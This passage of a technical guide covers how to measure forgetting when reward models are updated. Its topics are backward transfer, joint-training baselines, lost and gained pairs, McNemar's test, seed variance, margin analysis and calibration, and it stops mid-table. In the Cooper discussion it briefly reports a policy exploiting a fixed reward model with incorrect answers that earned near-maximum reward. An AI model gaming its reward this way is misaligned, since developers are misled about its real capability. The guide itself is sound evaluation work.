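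After two rounds the two measures give the same loss, because the first score is also the best earlier one. From the third round on, the loss under the forgetting measure is always at least as large as under backward transfer. Part of the extra loss can come from random variation. Suppose accuracy on a set has no trend, but varies between rounds with a standard deviation of 1 point because training is partly random. The best of two earlier scores will be about 0.6 points above the average, and the best of ten about 1.5 points above it. The forgetting measure would therefore show a loss that grows slowly with the number of rounds, even though the model has forgotten nothing. Chaudhry and colleagues mention the mean of the earlier scores as an alternative. The mean is less sensitive to one lucky round, but it understates the loss when a model has improved steadily before a fall.

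A team deciding whether to release an update also needs to compare it with the version now in use, which neither formula does directly. In the example, the changes from round 2 to round 3 are −0.10 on set 1 and +0.01 on set 2. This comparison can miss small losses that add up. A reward model that loses one point on set 1 in each of eight rounds may pass every comparison with its predecessor and still end up eight points worse. Developers should therefore also compare each update with a fixed reference point, such as the diagonal score. Determining whether a change of a point or two is more than chance requires a test on the individual pairs.

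### Weights and the chance level

Both formulas give every set the same weight, whatever its size. If set 1 in the example had 4,000 pairs and set 2 had 500, weighting by pairs would change backward transfer from −0.03 to −0.061. With the sizes reversed, it would be +0.001, and the update would seem harmless. Equal weights suit a team that cares equally about each round's judgments. Weights based on traffic show the effect on a typical user, but a rare and dangerous kind of error can then barely affect the average.

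The average also becomes less sensitive to a change on any one set as sets accumulate. With 20 earlier sets, a 10-point fall in accuracy on one of them lowers backward transfer by only half a point if the others stay the same.

A further complication is that a model can get half of all preference pairs right by guessing. Suppose a reward model knows the right answer for a share k of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

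$$\text{accuracy} = k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

An accuracy of 0.79 corresponds to k = 0.58, and 0.69 to k = 0.38. The 10-point fall on set 1 would mean that the share of pairs the model ranks at chance has risen from 42% to 62%, and the share it ranks reliably has fallen by about a third. Real reward models don't divide pairs this neatly, but the calculation shows why falls in pairwise accuracy are more serious than they look. For example, Bhandari and colleagues measured a fall from 66.1% to 55.4% on helpfulness pairs, which is two-thirds of the distance to chance.

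Forgetting alone would lower a model's accuracy only to 50%, the level of guessing, so a lower score suggests that the model has learned something that contradicts the old labels. For example, Anthropic's reward models trained only on helpfulness scored far below chance on harmlessness.

Accuracy losses in other fields are hard to compare with those of reward models because chance accuracy differs. A classifier of handwritten digits gets only about 10% right by chance, while a reward model choosing between two responses gets 50%, so the classifier can lose many more points. Label noise also lowers the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. If even a perfect reward model could match only 85% of the labels, its accuracy would be just 35 points above chance.

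### Comparing with a model retrained on all data

Accuracy on a legacy set can fall for several reasons. The update may have overwritten judgments that the model could have kept, the model may be too small to fit both the old and new judgments, or the new labels may contradict the old ones. To tell these causes apart, developers can train a fresh copy of the starting model on the data from all rounds at once and test it on the same legacy sets.

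If this jointly trained model scores 0.79 on set 1, the network can learn all three rounds' judgments together, and the way the developers updated it caused the 10-point fall. If it scores only 0.70, better updating could recover about one point, and the rest of the fall comes from limited capacity or conflicting labels. Repeating the joint training with a larger network helps to separate those two causes. If accuracy recovers, capacity was probably the problem. If it doesn't, developers should check whether the old and new labels contradict each other.

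A model can forget an old task even when the old and new labels agree completely. Liang and colleagues prove this for a simple classifier in which several phrasings express the same answer. The training examples are always correct, but they favour some phrasings over others. The classifier starts with a perfect score on the old task, but supervised training on the new task causes errors on the old one because the learned preference for certain phrasings also affects the choice of answer. The proof covers a linear model and a limited period of training, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in a reward model.

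The joint model also shows whether an update has learned enough. An update that changes nothing has a backward transfer of zero, and so does one that protects old judgments so strongly that it can't learn new ones. Chaudhry and colleagues call this inability to learn intransigence, and they define it for round k as

$$I_k = a^*_k - R_{k,k}$$

where $a^*_k$ is the jointly trained model's accuracy on the newest set. If that model scores 0.84 on set 3 in the example, intransigence is 0.04. Chaudhry and colleagues add that when methods reduce forgetting only at the price of more intransigence, either the network is full or the methods use its capacity badly.

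Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments with rotated digits show how misleading backward transfer can be without this comparison. They trained a network on 20 tasks in sequence, with either one or five passes over each task's data. With one pass, backward transfer was only −0.08 and final average accuracy was 0.53; with five, they were −0.40 and 0.43. These figures imply that the average score just after each task was about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five. So the network trained for one pass forgot little partly because it had learned little. Joint training on all the data reached 0.83 with one pass and 0.89 with five, so the network was large enough for all 20 tasks. Using a separate small network for each task avoided forgetting, but reached only 0.67 even with five passes.

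Joint training can fall short of the best achievable result, even though it is often treated as the upper limit. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. Learning the tasks one after another gave a backward transfer of −81.0 points and a final average of 31.4. Replaying earlier examples during training raised backward transfer to +1.5 and the average to 97.2. Joint training with the same amount of computation averaged only 82.6. On one task it scored 33.3, while a model trained on that task alone scored 100. The researchers attribute this to conflicts between the tasks' gradients. If they had used the joint model as their only reference, they would have underestimated the achievable average by almost 15 points, so the joint model is worth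 checking against the diagonal of the matrix before relying on it.

Chaudhry and colleagues accept an approximation when full retraining takes too much compute. A team could run the comparison every few rounds, or only after a suspicious drop in accuracy.

### An image reward model with gradient projection

*HPSv3++* reports accuracy on old and new test sets at each stage of updating a reward model that scores generated images. Few reward models have such published results. The paper moves an existing reward model, HPSv3, to a newer underlying vision-language model, then trains it in two stages on new judgments of images from Qwen-Image, a more capable generator. The new test sets cover aesthetic quality and how well an image follows its text prompt.

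| Version | Old test set | New: aesthetics | New: text-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HPSv3 | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 on the newer model | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After stage 1 | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After stage 2 | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

Backward transfer was −1.1 points relative to the version that entered stage 1, while accuracy rose by 7.5 points on aesthetics and 12.4 on text-following. The aesthetics gain is only 0.2 points relative to the original HPSv3, because much of the stage 1 improvement recovered accuracy lost in the move to the newer model.

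Stage 1 used gradient projection to protect the old judgments, removing the part of each new gradient that conflicts with one from old training pairs. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. If the dot product of the new and old gradients was positive, a step that lowered the new loss would lower the old loss as well, and the developers used the new gradient unchanged. Otherwise they replaced it with

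$$g_{\text{proj}} = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\lVert g_{\text{old}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{old}}$$

In a model with two parameters, a new gradient of (3, 1) conflicts with an old gradient of (−1, 1) because their dot product is −2. The formula changes the new gradient to (2, 2), which is at right angles to the old one. A very small gradient descent step using (2, 2) still lowers the new loss and leaves the old loss almost unchanged.

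The idea goes back to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, who used a separate gradient for every earlier task and looked for the closest direction that conflicted with none of them. *HPSv3++* uses a single gradient for all old data, so a step can raise the loss on one kind of judgment if it lowers the loss on another. The protection is also only approximate, because real steps aren't infinitely small and each old batch held just two of the 285,000 old training pairs on each of eight processors.

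We can't tell how much the projection helped, because neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes ordinary fine-tuning from the same starting point. The projection would have saved 6.5 points if ordinary fine-tuning had lowered accuracy on the old test set to 70%, but nothing if fine-tuning had also ended at 76.5%. Replay with the same old batches would be another useful comparison, since the projection uses old data at every step and plain replay might use it just as well. In the tests on rotated digits, which did include ordinary sequential training, projection raised backward transfer from −0.40 to −0.02 and final accuracy from 0.43 to 0.89 with five passes per task.

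After stage 2, backward transfer on the old test set was +9.1 points. The model may have learned to recognise better generators, which would help on test pairs whose images come from different generators, rather than simply recovering forgotten judgments. Stage 2 trained the reward model to rank images from different generators and added a component that infers from an image how capable its generator was. Accuracy on the old test set depended heavily on how the developers set up this component. It was 77.8% when they trained the component beforehand and froze it, and 86.7% when they trained it from scratch along with the rest of the model. It is also unclear whether stage 2 replayed old labelled pairs, because a figure caption names the old dataset as the source of labels while the text and appendix name the new one. These questions can't be answered from accuracy, which also doesn't measure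 the change in the spread of scores that the training was designed to produce.

### What stable benchmark scores show

Most studies of updated reward models have no legacy sets and report results on public benchmarks instead. Wang and colleagues used six public benchmarks to test SAVE, their method of labelling responses against a learned baseline. A second output of the reward model provides this baseline by predicting the average score of the current policy's responses to a prompt. They ran SAVE with two policies, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and compared it with continued offline training, in which the reward model kept learning from a fixed preference dataset.

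| Version | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 93.0 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 68.4 | 70.7 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Continued offline training | 93.1 | 75.3 | 80.6 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
| SAVE, 3B policy | 93.6 | 76.0 | 82.1 | 67.5 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
| SAVE, 4B policy | 93.9 | 76.1 | 82.3 | 68.6 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 77.3 |

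With the 4B policy, the average rose by 1.3 points. Continued offline training alone gained 0.4, so about 0.9 points came from the new method. With the 3B policy, the advantage over continued training was only 0.3 points, and accuracy on PPE Preference fell by 0.9 points even though the average rose. The result also depends on the algorithm that trains the policy. Training the 4B policy with GSPO instead gave an average of 76.5 and a JudgeBench score of 68.3, lower than before the update.

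These benchmarks can detect serious damage. When Wang and colleagues replaced the learned prediction with each group's mean score, accuracy with the 4B policy fell from 93.0% to 83.4% on RewardBench and from 68.4% to 60.0% on PPE Preference. Since guessing gives 50%, the reward model lost 22% of its advantage over chance on RewardBench and almost half on PPE Preference. The steady scores under SAVE are therefore good evidence against a general collapse, but weaker evidence about particular judgments from earlier rounds, which the benchmarks may not cover.

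*Cooper* reports a single benchmark curve. Its reward model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, given a reference answer, and is trained alongside the policy. Each update uses a correct solution, which a rule-based checker picks from the policy's responses, and a version of it that a language model has rewritten to end in a wrong answer. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 solutions the checker accepted were right. The reward model started at 89.42% on VerifyBench, a test of this task, and stayed near 89.7% throughout joint training, varying by less than half a point.

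This result shows that frequent updates need not make a reward model unstable. It is weak evidence about forgetting, because the model was updated and tested on the same skill, judging whether maths answers are correct. A harder test would be to update the model on maths and then retest it on something it learned earlier, such as judging medical safety.

Even on the benchmark itself, individual judgments can change while the score stays constant. At a score of 89.7%, about one judgment in ten is wrong. An update could correct all of these and make an equal number of correct judgments wrong without changing the score. The hidden loss is therefore at most about 10% of the judgments, or 24% for a benchmark with a score of 76%. Sanati and colleagues make the broader point that a learner can lose relevant knowledge with no immediate change in performance.

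A stable score also doesn't guarantee that a reward model is safe to train on. *Cooper* trained another policy on the same reward model without updating it, so the reward model couldn't forget anything and its VerifyBench accuracy stayed at 89.42%. The policy still found incorrect responses that earned almost the maximum reward, and its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell from 54.9% to 38.9%. When the reward model was updated jointly with the policy, average accuracy rose to 58.0%.

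## Comparing individual judgments before and after an update

An update that breaks 20 correct judgments and corrects none lowers accuracy on a legacy set of 1,000 pairs from 76% to 74%. So does an update that breaks 130 and corrects 110 others. Backward transfer is −2 points in both cases, but developers who have stored both versions' scores can tell the updates apart by comparing those scores pair by pair.

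### Lost and gained pairs

A lost pair is one that the reward model judged correctly before the update and wrongly after it. A gained pair is the reverse. Here are two updates with the same fall in accuracy:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 730 | 630 |
| Lost | 30 | 130 |
| Gained | 10 | 110 |
| Wrong before and after | 230 | 130 |
| Accuracy | 76% → 74% | 76% → 74% |

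Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) used this count in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* to study what language models forget during further training. They argue that remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another, so gains and losses shouldn't cancel. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models on 12 benchmarks. One pair was Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, which had extra training on code. The fall in average accuracy for this pair suggested little forgetting, but the count of lost answers showed a moderate amount, which the 2026 conference version of the paper defines as 10% to 20%.

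Some of the answers counted as forgotten had not really been forgotten. Models trained on code sometimes put the answer inside a program, where the grading software couldn't find it. Reward models don't have this problem because they output a number.

Researchers studying software updates call lost pairs "negative flips". *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studied image classifiers, divides the number of negative flips by the number of test items. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide it by the number of items that the old model got right. Case 1 has a rate of 3.0% by the first definition and 3.9% by the second, so published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

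### The correction for guessing

A model that guesses will lose and gain some answers by luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among *k* options. For every *k* − 1 wrong guesses there is then one lucky guess on average, so a model with accuracy $a$ has guessed correctly on a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the items. An item is lost by chance when a lucky guess before training meets a wrong answer after it:

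$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

The expected share of items gained by chance is the same. Harmon and colleagues subtract this figure from the observed shares and set negative results to zero. In their example, a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and it loses 10% of its answers. They report a corrected loss of about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.

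With two options, the formula reduces to the product of the two error rates, which in both cases above is 0.24 × 0.26, or 6.2%. In case 2, the correction lowers the lost share from 13% to 6.8% and the gained share from 11% to 4.8%, so the net loss is still about 2 points. In case 1, it lowers both shares to zero, so the net loss disappears.

That result is misleading because the formula assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. Harmon and colleagues sampled their models' answers randomly, so a model could guess differently each time, whereas a reward model normally gives the same pair the same scores. If an update changed nothing, no pairs would be lost, yet the formula would still predict that about 6% would be lost by chance. An ordinary update starts from the old parameters and probably preserves many of the old guesses. The raw counts are therefore a better starting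 point for reward models, and a retrained copy of the old model gives a more realistic estimate of accidental changes.

### McNemar's test

Suppose an update makes the reward model neither better nor worse on this kind of pair. Each pair whose judgment changes is then equally likely to be lost or gained, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items, measures how far the counts depart from an even split. With L lost pairs and G gained pairs, the statistic is

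$$\chi^2 = \frac{(L-G)^2}{L+G}$$

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven less than 5% of the time. The statistic is 20²/40 = 10 in case 1 (p ≈ 0.002) and 20²/240 = 1.67 in case 2 (p ≈ 0.20).

The second update changed six times as many judgments as the first but gives weaker evidence of a net decline. With 40 fair coin tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √40, or 6.3, so a difference of 20 is rare. With 240 tosses, the standard deviation is 15.5, and a difference of 20 is not unusual. Pairs that stayed right or stayed wrong don't enter the formula because they don't favour either version.

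Readers cannot compute the statistic from a report that gives only the two accuracies. The number of changed pairs could be anything from 20 to 500, and the statistic would be 20 at the low end of that range and 0.8 at the high end.

The formula is an approximation that is less accurate when few pairs change. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which also tests two-way choices, uses a common correction that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 9.0 and 1.5 for the two cases. For very small counts, developers can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with eight changes in one direction and one in the other. The probability of a split at least this uneven is 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹, or 0.039, while the uncorrected formula gives 0.020. A small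 slice such as medical safety may well have only nine changed pairs.

A high p-value doesn't mean that an update is harmless. A confidence interval makes this clearer, because it gives the range of net changes that fit the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the difference on each item. Here the difference is −1 for a lost pair, +1 for a gained pair and 0 for the rest, and the standard error of the average over *n* pairs is approximately

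$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{L+G}{n} - \left(\frac{L-G}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

The 95% interval is the observed change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It runs from −3.2 to −0.8 points in case 1 and from −5.0 to +1.0 in case 2. If developers treated the two accuracies as results from separate test sets, they would get −5.8 to +1.8 in both cases and miss the clear decline in case 1.

So in case 2 the model may have lost nothing on average, or as much as five points. It also reversed 130 judgments that had been correct. Those reversals are worth investigating even if the net change is zero, because the lost pairs may concern more important matters than the gained ones.

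### Pairs that share a prompt

McNemar's test assumes that pairs are independent. This assumption fails when a legacy set contains several pairs from one prompt or conversation, because one change in the model can reverse its judgments on all of them. Miller calculated standard errors on three benchmarks with and without adjusting for such groups. The adjustment made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each text, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which repeats each question in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it changed the standard error by only 10%.

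For groups of equal size *m*, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between changes within a group. Suppose the 1,000 pairs in case 1 come from 250 prompts with four pairs each, and ρ is 0.5. The variance is then 2.5 times as large, the statistic drops from 10 to 4, and the p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.046.

Developers rarely know ρ, but they can use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test set. They draw 250 prompts at random from the 250 in the set, with repeats allowed, and keep every pair for each prompt drawn. They calculate the net change on this new set, repeat the procedure perhaps 10,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, implements this kind of resampling. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language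 Models* (2026) likewise keeps all paraphrases of a question together.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, because a formula for grouped data gives the standard error directly. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a convenient formula, such as the median change in margin.

### Variation between training runs

All these intervals treat the models as fixed. They account for variation between samples of pairs, but not between training runs. Training depends on a random seed, which sets the order of the examples and some of the starting parameters.

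Changing the random seed alone can reverse many judgments. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, trained the language model BERT with different seeds on several classification tasks. When the task was to recognise duplicate questions, average accuracy was 90.8% for the old models and 90.6% for the new ones, but 2.3% of all answers went from right to wrong. On a task with only about 300 test items, 11.4% did. Taking the majority vote of five models cut the average rate of these flips across seven tasks from 4.3% to 1.9%, which suggests that many of them came from randomness in individual training runs.

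Reward models vary too, even when they are trained under identical conditions. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten this way, with scores from 1 to 20. Across the ten models, the variance of a pair's margin averaged 2.37 for chat prompts and 0.09 for reasoning prompts, which correspond to standard deviations of about 1.5 and 0.3. A margin change of 1 would therefore be ordinary on a chat pair but surprising on a reasoning pair, so developers should measure this variation separately for each slice.

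Evaluators can estimate how many judgments a new seed alone would change by repeating the previous round's training with another seed and counting the pairs lost and gained between the two copies. If 30 pairs are lost and 30 gained, the 40 changes in case 1 are no more than a new seed would cause. But because more of those 40 pairs were lost than gained, they would still be evidence that this particular model got worse.

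It is harder to establish whether the new data caused the decline. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared language models that differed only in training seed. If the seed had no effect beyond sampling noise, about 5% of comparisons should have reached a p-value below 0.05. Significant differences were more common than expected on the question-answering benchmark NQ, but rarer on HellaSwag, which tests commonsense sentence completion. McNemar's test can therefore correctly find that one model is worse than another when the only cause is random variation in training.

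A team needs a confidence interval for a trained model to decide whether to release it, and several training runs to decide whether to keep a dataset or training method. Suppose three runs of the same update change accuracy by −2.0, −0.5 and −1.1 points. The average is −1.2, but with so few runs the 95% interval extends from about −3.1 to +0.7, so the training data may not have caused the drop.

Comparing two methods on the same seeds gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared two ways of merging adapters, each with three seeds. For each seed, both methods used the same trained adapters. Each method's score on a search task varied by 3.0 to 3.3 points between seeds, but the difference between the methods had a standard deviation of only 0.40 points.

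### How many pairs a tolerance test needs

McNemar's test can provide evidence of a loss, but before release a team usually wants evidence that any loss is smaller than some tolerance, such as 2 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes such bounds in advance so nobody can adjust them to fit the result.

The update passes if the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval lies above −2 points:

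$$\text{observed change} - 1.645 \times SE > -0.02$$

Neither case above passes. The lower end is −3.0 in case 1 and −4.5 in case 2, even though McNemar's test found no significant decline in case 2.

Now suppose the true net change is zero. The observed change will still vary around zero, with a standard deviation of one SE. To pass 80% of the time, the update must still pass when the observed change is 0.842 standard errors below zero, because 80% of results lie above that point. The tolerance must therefore cover 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. If a share *v* of all pairs changes and the net change is zero, the standard error is √(*v*/*n*). Solving for *n* gives

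$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\, v}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the tolerance. With *v* = 0.10 and δ = 0.02, about 1,540 pairs are enough. This is Miller's sample-size formula with a one-sided threshold in place of his two-sided one.

| Share of pairs that change | Pairs needed for a 2-point tolerance | Pairs needed for a 1-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 620 | 2,470 |
| 10% | 1,540 | 6,180 |
| 24% | 3,710 | 14,840 |

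The calculation gives too few pairs if the update has done slight damage. If the true change is −1 point, only 1 point of the tolerance is left, and the team needs about 6,180 pairs for the same chance of passing. It needs even more if the pairs include groups of related ones. With a slice of 300 pairs, the team can only rule out losses of about 4.5 points or more with 80% probability, again assuming that 10% of pairs change and the true loss is zero.

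Earlier rounds give the best estimate of the share of judgments that will change. If there are none, one option is Wang's rule of thumb, based on comparisons of many language models, that the variance of the difference is roughly *a*(1 − *a*) for a model with accuracy *a*. At 76% accuracy the variance is 0.18, so a 2-point tolerance requires about 2,820 pairs. An updated reward model probably resembles its predecessor more than two separate language models resemble each other, so this is likely more pairs than necessary.

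### Changes in the margin

Counts of lost and gained pairs ignore how much the margin changed, where the margin is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. A pair whose margin falls from 1.2 to 0.1 still counts as correct, although another small drop could reverse the judgment. A pair counts as lost if its margin falls from 0.05 to −0.05, even though the two scores were nearly equal both before and after the update. Subtracting the old margin from the new one for each pair measures the size of the change and can reveal damage before any judgment flips.

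Developers should look at margin changes across the whole legacy set, because watching only the pairs whose margins were already small may miss some of the judgments an update breaks. In Sheng and Lu's tests of updates to language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the old model's low confidence only partly explained which correct answers an update broke, and it explained less on harder tasks.

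The most detailed published example is the study of sequential preference training by Bhandari and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective and then another, in both orders, on four datasets, using direct preference optimisation and LoRA adapters. HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The researchers built pairs for verbosity and coherence from HelpSteer2, and pairs for instruction-following and honesty from UltraFeedback. The training sets ranged from 1,878 to 9,000 pairs and the test sets from 422 to 1,000.

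For a prompt *x* with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the implied reward margin is

$$r = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l|x)}\right]$$

Here π is the probability that the trained policy assigns to a response, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability under the original model, and β is a constant, 0.3 in this study. A positive margin means that training has shifted the policy towards the preferred response. During training, the reference for each stage was the model at the start of that stage, but every evaluation used the original model, so margins from different stages share one zero point. The original model's margins are all zero and ties count as half, so it scores 50%, which in this study means no change from the original model rather than random guessing.

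The table gives results on the first objective before and after training on the second.

| Dataset | Order of training | Accuracy on the first objective | Average margin on the first objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 67.0% → 61.4% | 0.925 → 0.707 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 66.1% → 55.4% | 0.731 → 0.228 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% → 80.1% | 4.048 → 3.776 |
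| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% → 57.0% | 0.925 → 0.720 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 95.6% → 95.9% | 14.071 → 16.930 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 67.3% → 57.4% | 0.622 → 1.230 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, then honesty | 85.1% → 87.8% | 8.195 → 15.114 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction-following | 82.4% → 84.1% | 5.331 → 13.114 |

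The paper doesn't report how many pairs were lost and gained, but the accuracies limit how many can have changed. Even if as many pairs as possible changed, McNemar's statistic for the five falls would range from 4.4 to 14.6, above the 3.84 threshold. If the pairs are independent, sampling of test pairs is therefore unlikely to explain these falls. Random variation in training could still explain them, because the study used a single seed.

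On HH-RLHF, training on the later objective damaged performance on the earlier one, even though the researchers found no pairs with reversed labels and fewer than 1% of prompts appeared in both sets. On UltraFeedback, training on each objective improved performance on the other. After training on instruction-following alone, the policy had 84.3% accuracy on honesty, probably because the same responses tend to score well on both. Before an update, developers can test whether training on the new data alone helps or harms the old judgments.

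### A higher average margin with lower accuracy

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin almost doubled after harmlessness training, from 0.622 to 1.230, while accuracy fell by 9.9 points. A few very large increases can raise the average even when many other margins fall below zero.

A reward model might have a margin of +1.5 on seven of ten pairs and −1.5 on the other three, giving an average margin of 0.6 and an accuracy of 70%. If two margins are +8, four are +0.5 and four are −1.5 after an update, the average has doubled to 1.2, but accuracy has fallen to 60%.

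Something similar may have happened here. Harmlessness training produced very large margins on this dataset, averaging 13.2 on the harmlessness pairs. In some helpfulness pairs, the safer response is probably also labelled more helpful. The margins on those pairs could have risen sharply while others fell below zero. The published figures don't include the full distribution of reward margins, so they can't confirm this. Bhandari and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as the clearer sign of damage. Anyone reporting an average margin should also report the median and the share of pairs below zero, because a few extreme values barely affect them.

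### Which pairs changed

To find where the changes were concentrated, the researchers sorted the test pairs by their margin after the first stage and divided them into four equal groups. For this analysis, they defined the margin differently, as the difference in average log-probability per token, without a reference model. The table gives the average change in margin for each group, and a negative number means the average margin fell. The paper subtracts in the opposite direction, so its signs are reversed.

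| Order of training | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter | Pairs whose margin rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 | 47.5% |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 | 39.3% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | −0.011 | +0.005 | +0.016 | +0.083 | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | +0.035 | +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.019 | 43.1% |
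| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 | 71.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | +0.017 | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.064 | 51.3% |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following, then honesty | +0.106 | +0.104 | +0.240 | +0.805 | 80.8% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instruction-following | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 | 78.3% |

When harmlessness training damaged helpfulness on HH-RLHF, margins fell most on the pairs that the policy had judged most confidently, so a large margin did not protect a pair from loss. On UltraFeedback, margins rose most on the most confident pairs, but about a fifth of the margins still fell, which the rising averages don't show.

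Sorting pairs by the old margin can create a pattern by itself, because margins that were high by chance tend to shrink after any retraining and those that were low by chance tend to rise. Chance alone could produce the pattern for coherence on HelpSteer2 (+0.035 in the lowest quarter and −0.019 in the highest). It can't fully explain the helpfulness losses on HH-RLHF, where the average over all pairs also fell, and it would push the UltraFeedback results in the opposite direction. Developers can reduce the problem by training a second copy of the old model with another seed and sorting the pairs by its margins. They then measure the change from the original copy, whose chance variation did not affect the grouping.

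### What near-orthogonal gradients suggest

The gradients of the old and new training objectives were, on average, almost at right angles in all eight runs, even where accuracy fell by 10 points. Their average cosines ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, whereas directly opposed gradients would have a cosine of −1.

Forgetting is still possible. The old objective's gradient is an average over pairs, so a step at right angles to it can raise some margins and lower others. Small effects can also build up over hundreds of steps. The researchers propose indirect causes, such as drift in the model's internal representations or the absence of old examples, but call their evidence suggestive. They measured the gradients only five to eight times per run, on a small batch and only for the adapter's parameters.

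They also found that the second stage moved the adapter at right angles to its position after the first. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison was mostly between the second update and random numbers. The adapter's parameter vector had a length of about 49 after the first stage on every dataset, and the usual random starting values for an adapter of this size already have a length of about 48.9. The distance moved didn't predict forgetting either. The adapter moved furthest on UltraFeedback (16% of its length), where accuracy rose, and least on HelpSteer2 (about 5%), where accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points.

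### From a policy's implied reward to a reward model

The implied reward in Bhandari and colleagues' study differs from a separate reward model's score in two ways. The implied margin adds up log-probabilities over all the words of a response, so its size can depend on the response's length. It also measures change from a base model, so a pair can count as correct even if the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher probability. In a separate reward model, a positive margin means that the preferred response scores higher.

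Similar forgetting is plausible in the two kinds of model because both learn from preference pairs with a loss that depends on the margin, and both use shared parameters for old and new judgments. The effects of training order and of compatibility between objectives may therefore carry over to reward models. The amount of forgetting may differ, since the study covers only one 8-billion-parameter model and only adapter training. Repeating the study with a reward model would require the same datasets and a different output layer, and the researchers could also publish the counts of lost and gained judgments.

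## Calibration error across update rounds

The margin between two responses' scores implies a probability that the label favours the higher-scoring one. An update can change thousands of these probabilities without reversing any judgment, so counts of lost and gained pairs may not reflect the change. Developers check the probabilities by comparing them with how often the labels favour the higher-scoring response.

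### Three measures of error

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities come true at the predicted rate. Of all the legacy pairs to which it gives 80%, the labels should agree on 80%. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, writes this as

$$P(A \text{ preferred} \mid \text{predicted probability} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

*SWE-RM* (2025) applies the same definition to a reward model for coding agents, whose score is the estimated probability that an attempt succeeded. It shows that errors in this estimate bias the policy's training.

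Few pairs share exactly the same probability, so developers group pairs with similar confidence. Confidence here means the probability of whichever response the model scores higher, so it never falls below 50%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs in each group:

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

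Suppose an update has this effect on 1,000 legacy pairs:

| Confidence | Pairs before | Accuracy before | Pairs after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 300 | 0.57 | 100 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 400 | 0.74 | 200 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 0.93 | 700 | 0.79 |

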